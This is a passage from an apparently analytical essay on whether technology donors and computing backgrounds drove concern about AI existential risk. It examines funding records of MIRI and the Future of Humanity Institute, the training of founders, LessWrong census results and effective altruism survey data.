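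Thiel's public descriptions of the institute fit this. A 2014–15 speaker's biography published by SMU, a university in Dallas, includes the line that he "funds the artificial intelligence research of the Singularity Institute". The institute had changed its name by then, so the line was probably some years old. It appears in a list of his causes that does not mention extinction. He also did not single the institute out. At a 2010 philanthropy event covered in Xconomy's *Peter Thiel Challenges Silicon Valley’s Wealthy to Back “Breakthrough” Philanthropic Causes*, he offered the same match to eight groups, including the Foresight Institute.

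He later spoke of the institute with disappointment, saying that he had backed people who were building AI and that they had grown more and more pessimistic about it. This is a recollection, and it makes his position sound simpler than it was in the 2007 appeal. Still, it suggests that the best-known of the early technology donors believed he was paying for progress in AI and regretted getting a warning about it, which counts against the view that those donors meant to fund a warning.

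Thiel stopped giving in 2015, just as the fear of AI was becoming respectable. Nate Soares, who became MIRI's executive director that year, called a conference in Puerto Rico that January the turning point at which leading academics began to take AI risk seriously.

Without Thiel and a few other rich enthusiasts, the institute would have had to cut its work sharply and might have closed. Donors' choice of whom to fund can therefore explain why Yudkowsky had an organisation from which to argue, but not what he argued. He had changed his mind before Thiel gave anything, and he then held to his view against Thiel's hopes.

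### Readers who became donors

Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer and co-founder of Skype, fits the critics' picture of a technology donor better than Thiel does, because he gave out of fear. By the usual account, he read Yudkowsky before he gave money. He has named MIRI as a key source of his views on AI risk. From 21 December 2010 to 20 January 2011, he and Edwin Evans, another entrepreneur, matched donations to the institute up to $125,000. A few months later, he was corresponding with GiveWell about the institute's work.

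Kahn (2020), in *He's worried A.I. may destroy humanity*, instead says Tallinn's concern began with his experience as an early investor in DeepMind, the London AI company that Google later bought. This is hard to accept because DeepMind was only founded in 2010, and by that December Tallinn was already raising money for the institute. His experience as an investor may well have deepened a worry he already had.

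If the usual account is right, Yudkowsky, the institute's founder, persuaded Tallinn before Tallinn gave it money, so the researcher influenced the donor rather than the reverse. But Tallinn was already a programmer when he first read Yudkowsky, so we can't tell from his case whether the arguments would have persuaded a rich biologist as easily.

Other donors arrived by the same route. In February 2010 Yudkowsky began *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, fan fiction that he published chapter by chapter over five years. When MIRI asked people who had given more than $3,000 in 2013 how they first came across the institute, four named the story. Reinhart, whose remarks suggest he worked in the games industry, had never donated before he read the tax returns. He then decided that he should, and MIRI now lists a Brandon Reinhart among its past contributors, with $50,050.

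Soares was working at Google when he attended a MIRI workshop in December 2013. MIRI hired him within months and put him in charge the following year. He too is on the list of contributors, with $33,230. Yudkowsky's writing was evidently persuading people, but it circulated mostly on a blog, a forum and a fan fiction site, which were likely to have many programmers among their readers. Persuasion and recruitment were working together, and the donor records are not enough to separate their effects.

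Some donors also gained formal power. By 2011, according to a comment on Reinhart's article, three major recent donors sat on the institute's five-member board, alongside Yudkowsky and its president, Michael Vassar. That majority could have changed the institute's direction, but the donors had chosen to support an organisation already known for worrying about AI. The nearest it came to changing direction afterwards was in 2013, when it decided to do less outreach and more mathematics, and that committed it further to the same concern.

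### What the list of contributors leaves out

As of 30 April 2026, MIRI's *Top Contributors* lists more than 180 of the organisation's 4,813 contributors to date. Open Philanthropy comes first with $15,925,143. Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, has given $5,411,216, Tallinn $1,631,447 and the Thiel Foundation $1,627,000. Most of the individuals lower on the list gave between $5,000 and $100,000 in total.

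The critics are right that most of the institute's largest donors are from technology. MIRI's *Transparency and Financials* names or describes the twelve that have given at least $500,000, and nine of them fit that description. Five made their money in cryptocurrency or invested in it. The other four are Thiel, Tallinn, the developer of a video codec, and Open Philanthropy, with its Facebook fortune.

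The list is much less useful for working out who influenced what, because it gives lifetime totals without dates. Thiel and Tallinn have similar totals, but Thiel gave between 2006 and 2015, whereas Timelines records grants of $280,000 and $543,000 from Tallinn in 2020 alone. If MIRI credits both grants to him, they make up half his total. The 2024 version of MIRI's *Transparency and Financials* still had Tallinn three places below the Thiel Foundation. The totals also include "matching funds leveraged", so a donor may get credit for money that someone else gave.

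The list includes only donors of $5,000 or more who wish to be named, and it omits some important ones. Zahra, who supplied more than a third of the large gifts in 2007, is not on it. Neither is Brian Atkins, who helped found the institute and may have paid Yudkowsky's first grants. In 2021 an anonymous donor gave $15.6 million in cryptocurrency, nearly as much as Open Philanthropy's lifetime total. MIRI thanked Dustin Moskovitz for a further $10 million in *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026), but that gift does not appear under his name on the list.

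Most of the money came late. Open Philanthropy made its first grant to MIRI in August 2016, sixteen years after the institute was founded. Almost all of Buterin's total came from two gifts, in 2017 and 2021. MIRI took in $5.2 million from 2010 to 2013 and nearly five times as much in 2021 alone, but Ord had already published his estimates in 2020. The largest gifts to MIRI therefore came too late to explain why AI moved up the list between 2008 and 2020.

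Much of the growth also depended on cryptocurrency prices. MIRI has observed that donors who hold cryptocurrency give generously in boom years, and it listed low prices among the possible reasons for a weak fundraiser in 2019. Around January 2014, Jed McCaleb, who created the payment system Ripple, gave $500,000 worth of its currency, equal to 40% of that year's contributions. Income that rises and falls with cryptocurrency prices mainly reflects donors' luck, so it is poor evidence that more people had come to fear AI.

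## Did its donors steer the Future of Humanity Institute towards AI?

FHI also began with money made in computing. James Martin, an IT entrepreneur and author, endowed a research school at Oxford University in 2005, and the school funded FHI among other groups. If technology donors pushed researchers towards AI, there should be signs of it in FHI's records.

Anders Sandberg, a neuroscientist by training who worked at FHI from 2006 until it closed, set out the institute's income in a footnote to *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (Sandberg, 2024). He warned that his history would be neither unbiased nor complete. He gave these sums for the years before 2017, and the shares are calculated from them.

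| Source | Years | Amount | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Martin School, first grant and extensions | 2006–2012 | £1.3 million | 31% |
| Martin School, programme on future technology | 2012–2014 | £1.2 million | 29% |
| Amlin, a reinsurance company | 2013–2016 | £0.9 million | 22% |
| Private individuals | before 2016 | £760,000 | 18% |

Sandberg also mentioned £225,000 from a private donor, which supplemented the programme on future technology. The table includes it in the £760,000, which makes the total £4.16 million and the Martin School's share 60%. If the £225,000 was additional, the total is about £4.39 million, of which the school gave 57%, Amlin 21% and private donors 22%. Sandberg's own split of 60%, 20% and 20% fits either total after rounding.

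So well over half of this money came through a school endowed with a computing fortune. Some of the private donors may have been technology people too.

The split leaves out research grants, including two relevant ones. The European Union paid for a project on human enhancement from 2006 to 2008, and in 2015 FHI's researchers won $1.8 million from an AI safety programme that Elon Musk had funded. Including both would raise enhancement's share of the early money and AI's share of the late money.

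### What James Martin wanted

Martin studied physics at Oxford in the 1950s, started out as a rocket scientist and made his fortune writing and consulting about computers. He wrote more than 100 textbooks, according to the Oxford Martin School's *Dr James Martin*. *Technology guru sets up 21st Century School* (Garner, 2005) put the gift at £60 million (Ough puts it at more than £70 million) and named climate change and leisure among the first subjects the school would tackle. *Oxford tackles the future* (Physics Today, 2005) gives similar examples, global warming and shorter working hours. Martin told Garner that an American university would have looked for a technological solution, and that "we need to look at more than that".

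He did worry about AI. Martin (2000) had argued that computers were developing an "alien intelligence", radically different from human intelligence and more powerful in the areas it focused on. Martin (2007), in *The 17 Great Challenges of the Twenty-First Century*, listed the singularity twelfth and wrote that people would need technical controls to make machines act in their interests. But he listed existential risk separately, as the thirteenth challenge, with a genetically modified pathogen as his example. The other challenges ranged from poverty and terrorism to the emptying of the oceans.

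Martin's worry about computers fits the familiarity account. When he wrote about extinction, though, the danger he named was biological.

Bostrom sought Martin out. Ough (2025) recounts in *The Anti-Catastrophe League* that Julian Savulescu, another Oxford philosopher interested in human enhancement, told Bostrom about Martin's plan to fund research on the future. Bostrom then made his case to the university's development office. According to FHI legend, he also talked to Martin about existential risk and transhumanism at a dinner for donors, and Martin was "blown away". Bostrom no longer remembers which dinner happened when, and he says there was no single turning point. Martin later interviewed Bostrom for a film. *The Meaning of the 21st Century* (Future of Humanity Institute, 2015) lists the subjects as transhumanism, human extinction and future technologies.

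FHI got a small part of the gift. The endowment was to provide £3 million a year, according to CORDIS's *New Oxford research centre to tackle the world's greatest problems*. That comes to £21 million over seven years, and FHI's £1.3 million is about 6% of that total.

The James Martin 21st Century School supported many subjects that have little to do with computing. Its *Special edition summer newsletter 2010* (2010) lists 29 research programmes, including institutes for emerging infections, vaccine design, nanoscience in medicine and the oceans. FHI's entry covers catastrophic risks that might cause extinction, technologies that might change human nature, and methods for studying both. The entry doesn't mention AI, though Martin had by then supported FHI for five years.

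The school did expect FHI to look out for long-term, overarching issues, and Ian Goldin, the school's director, wanted researchers to be able to answer "so what?" about their work. FHI could have met both demands by studying pandemics.

### Work that paid the bills

FHI's early work was mostly on human enhancement, partly because the EU was paying for it. The project, ENHANCE, ran from 2006 to 2008, and FHI shared the work on cognitive enhancement with a neighbouring centre for practical ethics. Sandberg recalled that the staff produced what the grant required and tried to keep some time for the questions they cared about more.

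FHI had little room to choose its own direction. It employed only three researchers besides Bostrom, and academics from outside the institute sat on its hiring panels. Staff felt strong pressure to write papers that other academics would recognise as normal research. They produced 40 journal papers between November 2005 and July 2007, but wrote some of them mainly to satisfy a grant.

In a LessWrong comment that Sandberg quoted, Bostrom complained that FHI had too little unrestricted money, so it had to "chase academic funding pots" and do work that was less relevant to the problems it thought important. He feared that private donors would hold the less relevant work against FHI. Asked what he would do with unrestricted gifts, he said that his preferences probably matched those of someone who shared the Singularity Institute's view of the future.

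If he meant it, early funders were holding FHI back from working on AI. But he was addressing possible donors on a forum full of people who feared AI, and had an obvious reason to tell them he agreed. The dates of FHI's later research are better evidence, because they show whether he turned to AI before anyone paid him to.

### The research and the money, year by year

| Years | New money | Main research |
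|---|---|---|
| 2006–2008 | First Martin School grant; EU grant for enhancement | Ethics of enhancement; a roadmap for copying human brains into computers; the book and conference on catastrophic risks |
| 2009–2010 | Extensions of the Martin School grant | Bostrom starts a book on existential risk, and its AI chapter keeps growing; work on enhancement winds down |
| 2011–2012 | Programme on future technology; a fellowship in machine superintelligence | First FHI conference devoted to AI; FHI hires two AI safety researchers |
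| 2013–2014 | Amlin | Risk models in insurance; *Superintelligence* |
| 2015–2018 | AI safety grants; European Research Council; Open Philanthropy | AI policy and governance; biosafety; decisions under uncertainty |

AI was one of several topics at the 2008 conference, which Martin attended. FHI's members had discussed AI's dangers for years and counted it among the risks that worried them most, but it was not yet a core part of their academic work.

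That changed because of the book that became *Superintelligence*. Bostrom began it in 2009, and while writing the chapter on AI he soon found that the problems of superintelligence, especially of an AI that improves itself, were much deeper than he had expected. A study group at FHI discussed his drafts and wrote its own papers.

By January 2011 enough of a manuscript existed to hand out at FHI's first conference on AI, in Oxford. Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of DeepMind, spoke there. Sandberg dated the institute's turn to AI as its main subject to this conference.

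The programme on future technology also began in 2011, and most of its money arrived from 2012. By then Bostrom had been working on the AI chapter for about two years. The programme could explain his interest in AI only if he had anticipated the grant, and nothing in Sandberg's account or Ough's suggests that he did.

Progress in AI also came too late to explain why FHI first turned towards the subject. The chapter was already growing beyond what was planned before most of the machine learning advances of the early 2010s, which Sandberg described as surprising even to people in the field. Ough connects these advances with FHI's growing interest in AI, and they probably encouraged it.

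The influence of friends is harder to rule out. Bostrom and Yudkowsky had both belonged to the Extropians, often corresponded, and later wrote together, and Yudkowsky spoke at the 2008 conference. Even without a donor's influence, Bostrom could have got his concern about AI from Yudkowsky, or the same argument could have persuaded them both.

### Was the 2011 programme an AI grant in disguise?

The Martin School earmarked its second round of money for the study of long-range technological change. This made it hard to use the grant to study asteroids or supervolcanoes, but it didn't exclude the main alternatives to AI. According to the Oxford Martin School's *The Oxford Martin Programme on the Impacts of Future Technology*, the researchers studied machine superintelligence in detail and took a broader look at human enhancement, synthetic biology, biosecurity and surveillance. The programme's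 listed publications include *Superintelligence* and *Radical Abundance*, Drexler's 2013 book on nanotechnology.

The greater attention to AI therefore probably came more from Bostrom, who directed the programme, than from the title of the grant. The school may well have known what he was working on when it agreed to pay, in which case it backed a choice he had already made.

In one of the programme's best-known papers, Carl Frey and Michael Osborne devised a way of estimating which jobs machines could take over, and claimed that 47% of jobs might be at risk. Martin had told Garner in 2005 that people would lose more and more jobs to automation. There is no sign that he commissioned the paper, but it is closer to what he talked about in public than a book on superintelligence is.

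A smaller gift is an exception. It funded the Alexander Tamas Research Fellowship, a three-year post on machine superintelligence and the future of AI, and Sandberg forwarded the job advertisement to the Extropy chat list in January 2012 (*Oxford*, 2012). Tamas invests in technology companies. The fellow would study risks and foundations, would not have to build anything, and could come from computer science, mathematics or philosophy. Daniel Dewey held the post, which is listed as his title in a paper by Russell, Dewey and Tegmark.

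This was technology money for AI, two years before *Superintelligence*. The advertised salary was £29,099 to £39,107, or at most about £117,000 over three years, so the £225,000 that supplemented the programme would easily have covered the post. That sum may have funded the fellowship, though Sandberg didn't name the donor. The fellowship came a year after the AI conference and three years after Bostrom started his book, so it paid for one more person to work on a subject that FHI had already chosen.

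Amlin's money steered FHI towards insurance rather than AI, because FHI had to do insurance research in return. The company approached FHI because insurers all rely on much the same mathematical models of catastrophe, so an error in one model could hit the whole industry at once, as shared mistakes had hit the banks in 2007 and 2008. FHI studied how people in the industry judge risk and in 2015 produced a method for scoring this kind of shared exposure. Sandberg thought the work useful but not a natural fit, and FHI later handed it over to a collaboration with another Oxford institute.

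While Bostrom was finishing and publishing *Superintelligence*, FHI's biggest new donor was paying it to study insurance. The institute could do what a funder asked, as it had also shown with the EU grant. The lack of early requests for work on AI, apart from the fellowship, is therefore stronger evidence that donors did not steer it towards the subject.

### The money that followed the book

After 2014, donors did ask for work on AI. The largest of the 2015 awards was $1.5 million for a joint Oxford and Cambridge centre on AI policy, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Nick Bostrom*. The University of Oxford's announcement of the awards, *Elon Musk funds Oxford and Cambridge University research*, notes that FHI's growth had followed the book.

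Not all of this money came from technology. In December 2015 the Leverhulme Trust, a British charity founded on a soap fortune, gave £10 million for a centre on the future of intelligence. The centre was in Cambridge, and FHI was one of several partners, according to the Oxford Martin School's *£10 million grant for research into impacts of machine intelligence*. The European Research Council gave FHI itself €2 million to study how to make decisions when uncertainty is radical and the usual advice to be cautious is not enough. That subject applies equally to AI, pandemics and geoengineering.

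Open Philanthropy soon became FHI's largest donor by far. It gave £1.6 million in 2017 and £13.3 million in 2018, together about three and a half times the total in Sandberg's breakdown of the institute's funding for its first eleven years. The donation behind the second grant was then the largest in the history of Oxford's philosophy faculty. Much of it was never spent, because the faculty could handle few new appointments and later froze hiring. The size of the grant therefore overstates its effect on research into AI or anything else.

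By Oxford's account, Bostrom had helped to persuade Open Philanthropy before it paid him. The University of Oxford's *AI*, a statement written for a national assessment of research, cites an email in which Open Philanthropy's staff said that his work had directly informed their decisions. Universities write such statements to show their research's influence, so Oxford had reason to stress Bostrom's, but the funder's own testimony supports its account on this point.

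FHI grew to about 40 staff before the pandemic. Its largest team eventually worked on AI governance, the question of how governments and companies should handle AI even if engineers learn to make it safe. Allan Dafoe, a political scientist, set up the governance programme in 2017. It left the university in 2021 to escape the faculty's restrictions.

Sandberg described Open Philanthropy's money as unrestricted and wrote that it let FHI expand in whatever ways the staff thought would make the most difference. What FHI did in these years is therefore a rough guide to what its staff wanted to do once they no longer needed to chase grants, though people who hope for another grant usually keep their funder's interests in mind, even when the last one had no conditions.

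One subject they chose was biology. FHI set up a biosafety team during this expansion and took part in the UN's Biological Weapons Convention meetings in Geneva in December 2017. The team worried that new biotechnology would let many more people create dangerous pathogens. Its members and their colleagues studied how to trace an engineered pathogen to the laboratory that made it, and how scientists should treat findings that might help an attacker. Sandberg and Cassidy Nelson compared the threats from amateur biologists, disgruntled researchers and governments. Two other researchers compiled a record of dangerous pathogens escaping from laboratories.

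In early 2020 the team noticed the coronavirus outbreak and told colleagues to prepare to work from home. FHI researchers then set up a forecasting project that advised officials in several countries and reached 10,000 users a day. Its leader, Jan Kulveit, wanted to extend it to medium-range forecasts for the whole world. A philanthropic funder offered to pay for this further work on the pandemic, but according to Ough it never happened because the university found the grant too complicated to accept.

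FHI still gave more attention to AI than to pathogens. But a donor who wanted it to work only on AI would be unlikely to have left it free to build a biosafety team.

### Why Bostrom had an institute at all

The argument that donors shaped FHI by choosing whom to fund is strongest at its founding. As Sandberg observed, academic funders prefer subjects with high prestige, a track record, a clear target and a home in one discipline, and FHI had none of these. It needed a rich donor interested in big questions about technology. Martin had written about alien machine intelligence and took transhumanism seriously, so he was much more likely than, say, a property developer to be impressed by Bostrom. He also supported research on infectious disease, but the school's infections institute studied how new diseases emerge and spread, not whether one could end humanity. A philosopher with a degree in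 AI, among other subjects, led the only group in the school that worked on human extinction.

Nobody knows what Martin's school might have funded instead. In 2009 he offered $50 million to match other people's donations, and the school accepted 19 of more than 35 applications. The newsletter that reports these numbers doesn't name the rejected ones, so they may or may not have included a good proposal on engineered pathogens.

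Yet Martin can't have picked Bostrom for ranking AI first, because Bostrom's published list still put nanotechnology first in 2005. Martin backed a man willing to take all such dangers seriously. Bostrom's emphasis changed over the next six years, while Martin's school was paying for research on catastrophic risks in general and the EU was paying for research on enhancement.

Martin died in 2013, the year before *Superintelligence* came out. Without his money, Bostrom would presumably have kept writing about existential risk, as he had before 2005, and might still have come to fear AI most. But he would have had no study group to discuss the chapter, no conference at which to circulate it, and no institute for Open Philanthropy to enlarge.

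## Were these people computer scientists, and did computer scientists fear AI more?

Donors' money let Yudkowsky and Bostrom spread their fear of AI, but neither man seems to have got that fear from a donor. The critics could still be right that the fear came from familiarity with computers, but only if the founders and members were mostly computer scientists, and the computer scientists among them feared AI more than the others did.

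### The founders

The ten people below founded the main organisations, developed the arguments or supplied some of the early money.

| Person | Part played | Studied | Experience of computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eliezer Yudkowsky | Co-founded the Singularity Institute | Left school early; no degree | Self-taught; set out to build an AI |
| Nick Bostrom | Founded FHI | Philosophy, with earlier study of mathematics, physics, AI and computational neuroscience | Academic study only |
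| Anders Sandberg | Researcher at FHI | Computational neuroscience | Built computer models of memory |
| Toby Ord | Researcher at FHI; co-founded Giving What We Can | Computer science, then philosophy | Early papers on the theory of computation |
| Robin Hanson | Started Overcoming Bias | Physics and philosophy of science, then social science | About nine years in research on AI and statistics |
| William MacAskill | Co-founded effective altruism | Philosophy | None of note |
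| Holden Karnofsky | Co-founded GiveWell | Social studies | None of note; worked at a hedge fund |
| Jaan Tallinn | Donor | Physics | Professional programmer; co-founded Skype |
| Max Tegmark | Co-founded the Future of Life Institute | Economics and physics | Moved from cosmology to machine learning in mid-career |
| Carl Shulman | Researcher at the Singularity Institute and FHI | Philosophy, then law school | None of note |

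Ord is the only one of the ten with a degree in computer science, and he left the subject for philosophy. Four trained as philosophers (Bostrom, Ord, MacAskill and Shulman). Three studied physics before anything to do with computers (Hanson, Tallinn and Tegmark), which lends some support to the defender who told the potato-farming critic that a surprising number of these people were physicists.

So "computer-science founders" is wrong as a description of their degrees, though more accurate about how they had spent their time. Yudkowsky, Bostrom, Sandberg, Ord, Hanson and Tallinn had all programmed, studied computing or done research in it before AI risk became a recognised subject. Most of the founders were at ease with computers and abstract argument.

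The familiarity account fits Hanson poorly. He had worked in AI research longer than anyone else on the list, yet in 2008 he argued at length against Yudkowsky's view that a single AI could improve itself so fast that it would overtake the rest of the world. MacAskill, Karnofsky and Shulman had no background in AI research, but all three came to regard AI as one of the greatest dangers.

Ten people are too few for statistics, and a different ten would give a different picture. Including Brian Atkins would add an internet entrepreneur, and including Thiel, who studied philosophy and law, would add another non-programmer. But any list of early leaders would probably have few doctors or microbiologists. That could have mattered even if nobody overrated AI, because nobody in the group had spent a career worrying about germs and could argue for putting them first.

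### The members

The forum LessWrong has the best records of its members' professions. Scott Alexander, the blogger who answered Matthews in 2015, ran its early censuses, which were online questionnaires open to any user of the site. *2011 Survey Results* reports that about a third of the 1,090 respondents were computer scientists and another 4% worked in AI. Later censuses split computing into three groups.

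| Census | Responses | Practical computing | Other academic computing | AI | All computing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 1,195 | 29.0% | 6.1% | 3.3% | 38.4% |
| 2014 | 1,503 | 31.7% | 7.1% | 2.8% | 41.6% |
| 2022 | 186 | 36.0% | 5.1% | 18.0% | 59.1% |
| 2023 | 558 | 34.8% | 6.1% | 15.6% | 56.5% |

The critics are right that the forum was a lopsided group. Computing was by far its largest profession, though still a minority while AI was climbing the list of existential risks. The *2014 Survey Results* include 477 people in practical computing, such as programmers and IT staff, but only 29 in biology and 32 in medicine.

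Almost all of the increase between 2014 and 2022 came from people working in AI, whose share rose from 2.8% to 18.0%. Some of them had probably gone into AI because they already feared it. The later figures also come from far fewer people. The *2022 Survey Results* are based on 186 responses, 172 of them from the first week, so they may mostly describe the forum's keenest users.

Census respondents also reported how they had found the forum. In 2014, 385 of them (25.6%) had come through Yudkowsky's Harry Potter story, and only 20 named Hacker News, a news site popular with programmers. In 2011, 18 had come from an atheist blog and 11 from Hacker News. LessWrong evidently had many programmers because they were a large part of the audience for long essays and fan fiction about reasoning, not because somebody advertised it to them.

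Effective altruism drew on a wider range of people. Rethink Charity's annual survey of the movement received 2,513 valid responses in 2019. Among the 1,916 people who said what they had studied, computer science and mathematics were the most common subjects, economics came third and philosophy fifth. The computer scientists were no newer to the movement than respondents in general. About 45% of them had joined since 2017, and about half of all respondents had been involved for three years or less.

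Matthews described the 2015 conference as very white and very male, and the survey supports him, since 87% of respondents were white and 71% were men. It is less clear that tech workers dominated the movement, because people with mathematics degrees can also work in banks or schools. Nobody knows how well the respondents represent the membership, because there is no complete list of effective altruists to sample from.

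Rose (2021), in *Open Phil EA/LT Survey 2020*, described a narrower group, people doing longtermist work or interested in it. Of these, 68% had studied science, technology, engineering or mathematics, compared with about 45% of Harvard's undergraduates. Rose warned that she had spent only ten minutes looking for that comparison. The category includes biology, so it covers people who would work on pathogens as well as those who would work on AI.

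The respondents' universities give little support to the idea of a Silicon Valley movement. Relative to its size, Stanford, in the middle of Silicon Valley, supplied about as many respondents as Oxford did. The rate for the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) was about twice that of Oxford or Cambridge, as one would expect if engineers were especially drawn to longtermism, but Yale's rate was about as high as MIT's.

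### Which disaster they expected

Even if a group contains many programmers, they may not be the reason for its beliefs. The LessWrong censuses are useful here because they also asked which disaster was most likely to wipe out more than 90% of humanity before 2100. The answers follow, as shares of all respondents.

| Disaster | 2011 | 2012 | 2014 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineered pandemic | 17.8% | 23.0% | 20.6% |
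| Unfriendly AI | 16.5% | 13.5% | 16.2% |
| Nuclear war | 13.9% | 13.1% | 15.8% |
| Environmental collapse | 13.3% | 14.5% | 14.5% |
| Economic or political collapse | 12.3% | 11.6% | 10.0% |
| Natural pandemic | 8.2% | 8.4% | 7.5% |
| Nanotechnology | 4.2% | 4.1% | 3.1% |
| Asteroid | 4.2% | 3.6% | 4.3% |

(The 2011 figure for environmental collapse is recalculated from its 145 votes, because the published percentage doesn't match them.)

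More people chose an engineered pandemic than AI in all three years. The margin was only 14 votes in 2011, but it was 112 in 2012, when AI fell to third place behind environmental collapse. The forum had too few biologists and doctors to account for this. In 2014 there were 61 of them, and 310 people chose an engineered pandemic, so most of those 310 must have worked in something else. That is the opposite of what should happen if people most fear the technology they know best.

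These figures also weaken the recruitment account, which depends on an apparent consensus. Yudkowsky had been warning about AI for years by 2011, yet the members of the forum he had started did not agree that AI was the most likely killer. About five in six gave some other answer or none.

Participants in FHI's 2008 conference thought nanotechnology was as likely as AI to cause extinction. Three years later, LessWrong's members were four times as likely to choose AI as nanotechnology in the forum's census. The conference and the census involved different people and different questions, so the contrast doesn't prove that anyone changed their mind. But large gifts from the later donors can't explain nanotechnology's lower rank on the forum, because they came after the census.

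### The charge, and an answer with numbers

In *community bias in threat evaluation*, a LessWrong member predicted what various groups, including the forum itself, would call the greatest threat to humanity. Environmentalists would say global warming or pollution, a leftist blog might say inequality, and Catholic bishops might say abortion. Many people on LessWrong, with all its programmers, would say unfriendly AI. The member wrote that one of these groups might be right, but that all of their claims deserved caution.

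Another member replied with census results showing that, among people in the three computing categories, 14.4% thought AI was the most likely cause of mass death and 23.7% chose an engineered pandemic. The exchange probably took place in 2013, because one participant refers to the 2012 results as last year's.

The reply didn't include figures for respondents outside computing, but they can be estimated from the published totals if the 14.4% also comes from the 2012 census. There were 455 people in computing that year, so about 66 of them chose AI. About 94 of the roughly 730 other respondents, or 13%, also chose AI. By the same method, about 22% of those outside computing chose an engineered pandemic.

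| Group, 2012 | Chose AI | Chose an engineered pandemic |
|---|---|---|
| People in computing | 14.4% | 23.7% |
| Everyone else (estimate) | about 13% | about 22% |

A gap of one and a half points in groups of this size could easily be due to chance. The true gap might be as large as about five and a half points, or it might be up to about two and a half points in the opposite direction, so profession may still have a modest effect. But without the respondents in computing, AI's share would have fallen only from 13.5% to about 13%, and the top two dangers would have stayed in the same order.

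The member who started the discussion was not persuaded. The claim had never been that most computer scientists put AI first, only that they were likelier to do so than other people, and AI's share on LessWrong was very high "compared to most communities". (The member misread the table and quoted 14.5%, the figure for environmental collapse.)

Another participant then cited an astronomy forum's poll about the greatest danger of the twenty-first century, in which nuclear war came first with 19.8% and asteroids got 8.4%. The participant offered this as a counterexample because the astronomers had not put their own subject first. But 8.4% is more than double the share that asteroids got on LessWrong, and only 4.5% of the astronomy forum chose AI, a third of LessWrong's share. The comparison is rough, because the two polls asked different questions and the participant didn't report how many people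 had answered. It suggests that people give extra weight to the danger their community talks about, even when they don't rank it first.

Within LessWrong, then, profession made little difference, while the difference between the two forums was large. This makes sense if people's views on AI depended on the forum they read rather than their job. A doctor and a programmer who both read LessWrong saw the same essays about AI, which neither would have found on an astronomy forum.

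The comparison has two weaknesses. First, it groups together everyone in computing, although someone who maintains a company's website may know no more about AI than a lawyer does. Only 39 people in 2012 worked in AI itself, too few for a reliable separate figure. Second, members who didn't work in computing may also have been familiar with computers. They included many mathematicians, engineers and physicists, and people who dislike computers probably seldom joined the forum. If an interest in computers brought people to LessWrong, the doctors there may have been almost as familiar with computers as the programmers were.

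### Why the likeliest killer need not come first

The census answers don't mean that LessWrong users thought pandemics deserved more attention than AI. A disaster that killed 90% of humanity in 2012 would have left about 700 million people alive, more than lived on Earth in 1700. They might have rebuilt, in which case the disaster would not have been existential. Some disasters seem much more likely than others to prevent recovery.

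Suppose someone thinks there is a 10% chance that an engineered pandemic will kill nine in ten people before 2100, and a 5% chance that AI will. This person would choose the pandemic when asked the census question. But suppose they also expect only one in a hundred such pandemics to cause extinction, because some people live on islands or are immune, but expect half of such AI disasters to do so, because a machine with the wrong goals could pursue the survivors. The chance of extinction is then 0.1% from the pandemic and 2.5% from AI. Someone who puts the pandemic first in the census could therefore consistently think AI is 25 times as likely to cause extinction.

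The question's 2100 deadline matters too. In 2011 half the respondents expected the singularity in 2080 or later, and a quarter expected it in 2150 or later. Those who thought superintelligence would arrive after 2100 had no reason to name it as the most likely catastrophe before then, however much they feared it. By 2022 the median guess was about 2043. There were fewer respondents that year, and they were much more likely to work in AI, so the dates are not strictly comparable. But a shift of nearly forty years would lead many people to change their answer without changing their profession or their view of how dangerous such a machine would be.

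The effective altruism survey asked people to rate how many resources each cause should get. In its 2019 report on causes, Rethink Charity found that global poverty was still the most popular single cause. By average rating, AI came third, after poverty and research into which causes matter most, and biosecurity came fifth. When people had to choose one broad area, 41% chose the long-term future, which includes every existential risk.

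Effective altruists ranked AI above engineered pathogens as a priority in 2019, whereas LessWrong users in 2014 thought engineered pathogens were more likely to cause mass death. Part of the difference may be real change over five years, and part comes from asking different people a different question. The census question is the better test of the familiarity account. If programmers tend to exaggerate the danger they know, the exaggeration should affect what they think is likely to happen, and in 2012 it barely did.

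### What did go with a high ranking for AI

In the surveys, concern about AI was linked much more clearly to people's attachment to the community than to their profession. A commenter on the 2011 census scored 822 respondents on how long they had been in the community, how many of Yudkowsky's early essays they had read and how many points other users had given them. People with higher scores more often chose AI as the most likely cause of catastrophe. They also expected the singularity sooner and gave humanity a lower chance of reaching 2100 without a catastrophe.

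The same pattern appeared among effective altruists. In the 2018 survey, Rethink Priorities found much more support for prioritizing AI among LessWrong members than among non-members. In 2019, LessWrong members had 2.5 times the odds of giving AI top priority compared with otherwise similar non-members, with a margin of error from 1.8 to 3.4.

Odds are the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it isn't. For example, if 20% of non-members gave AI top priority, their odds would be one to four. Odds 2.5 times as high would mean about 38% of members did. Members were also about 20 percentage points more likely to choose the long-term future when they could choose only one area.

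The 2019 results suggest that LessWrong membership is not merely a sign that someone works with computers. Rethink Charity mostly reused its model from the year before. When building that model, it had tested people's academic subjects and found that some improved the predictions. But none of the associations it singled out as large in 2019 was with a subject. It also looked for patterns among 1,307 respondents using a wide set of characteristics, including field of study, membership and how active people were in the movement. Activity mattered most. The most active people tended to rank AI highly, while the less active preferred climate change.

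None of this explains much about any one person's views. The models of how people rated each cause accounted for only 2% to 11% of the variation in the ratings. Two people with the same politics, diet, memberships and route into the movement could still disagree completely about AI, and predicting someone's fear of AI from their social position would be only slightly better than guessing. Some of the weakness may come from the questions, since five options ranging from "no resources" to "top priority" measure belief crudely. But a better measure would have to explain far more of the variation before anyone could say that a person's background determines their view of AI.

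By the 2024 survey, AI had drawn level with global health and poverty at the top, and 35% of respondents called it a top priority. The analysts compared six characteristics: age, year of joining, ethnicity, gender, student status and engagement in the movement. Engagement was the strongest predictor of which causes people favoured. This fits the earlier results, but the analysts did not include profession or field of study, so their analysis can't show whether engagement mattered more than working in computing.

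*EA Survey*, which reports the 2022 round, found that ratings of biosecurity, nuclear security and animal welfare had risen in recent years, along with AI's. It is hard to see why an influx of programmers would raise the rating of animal welfare, though it might raise AI's.

### Persuasion or absorption?

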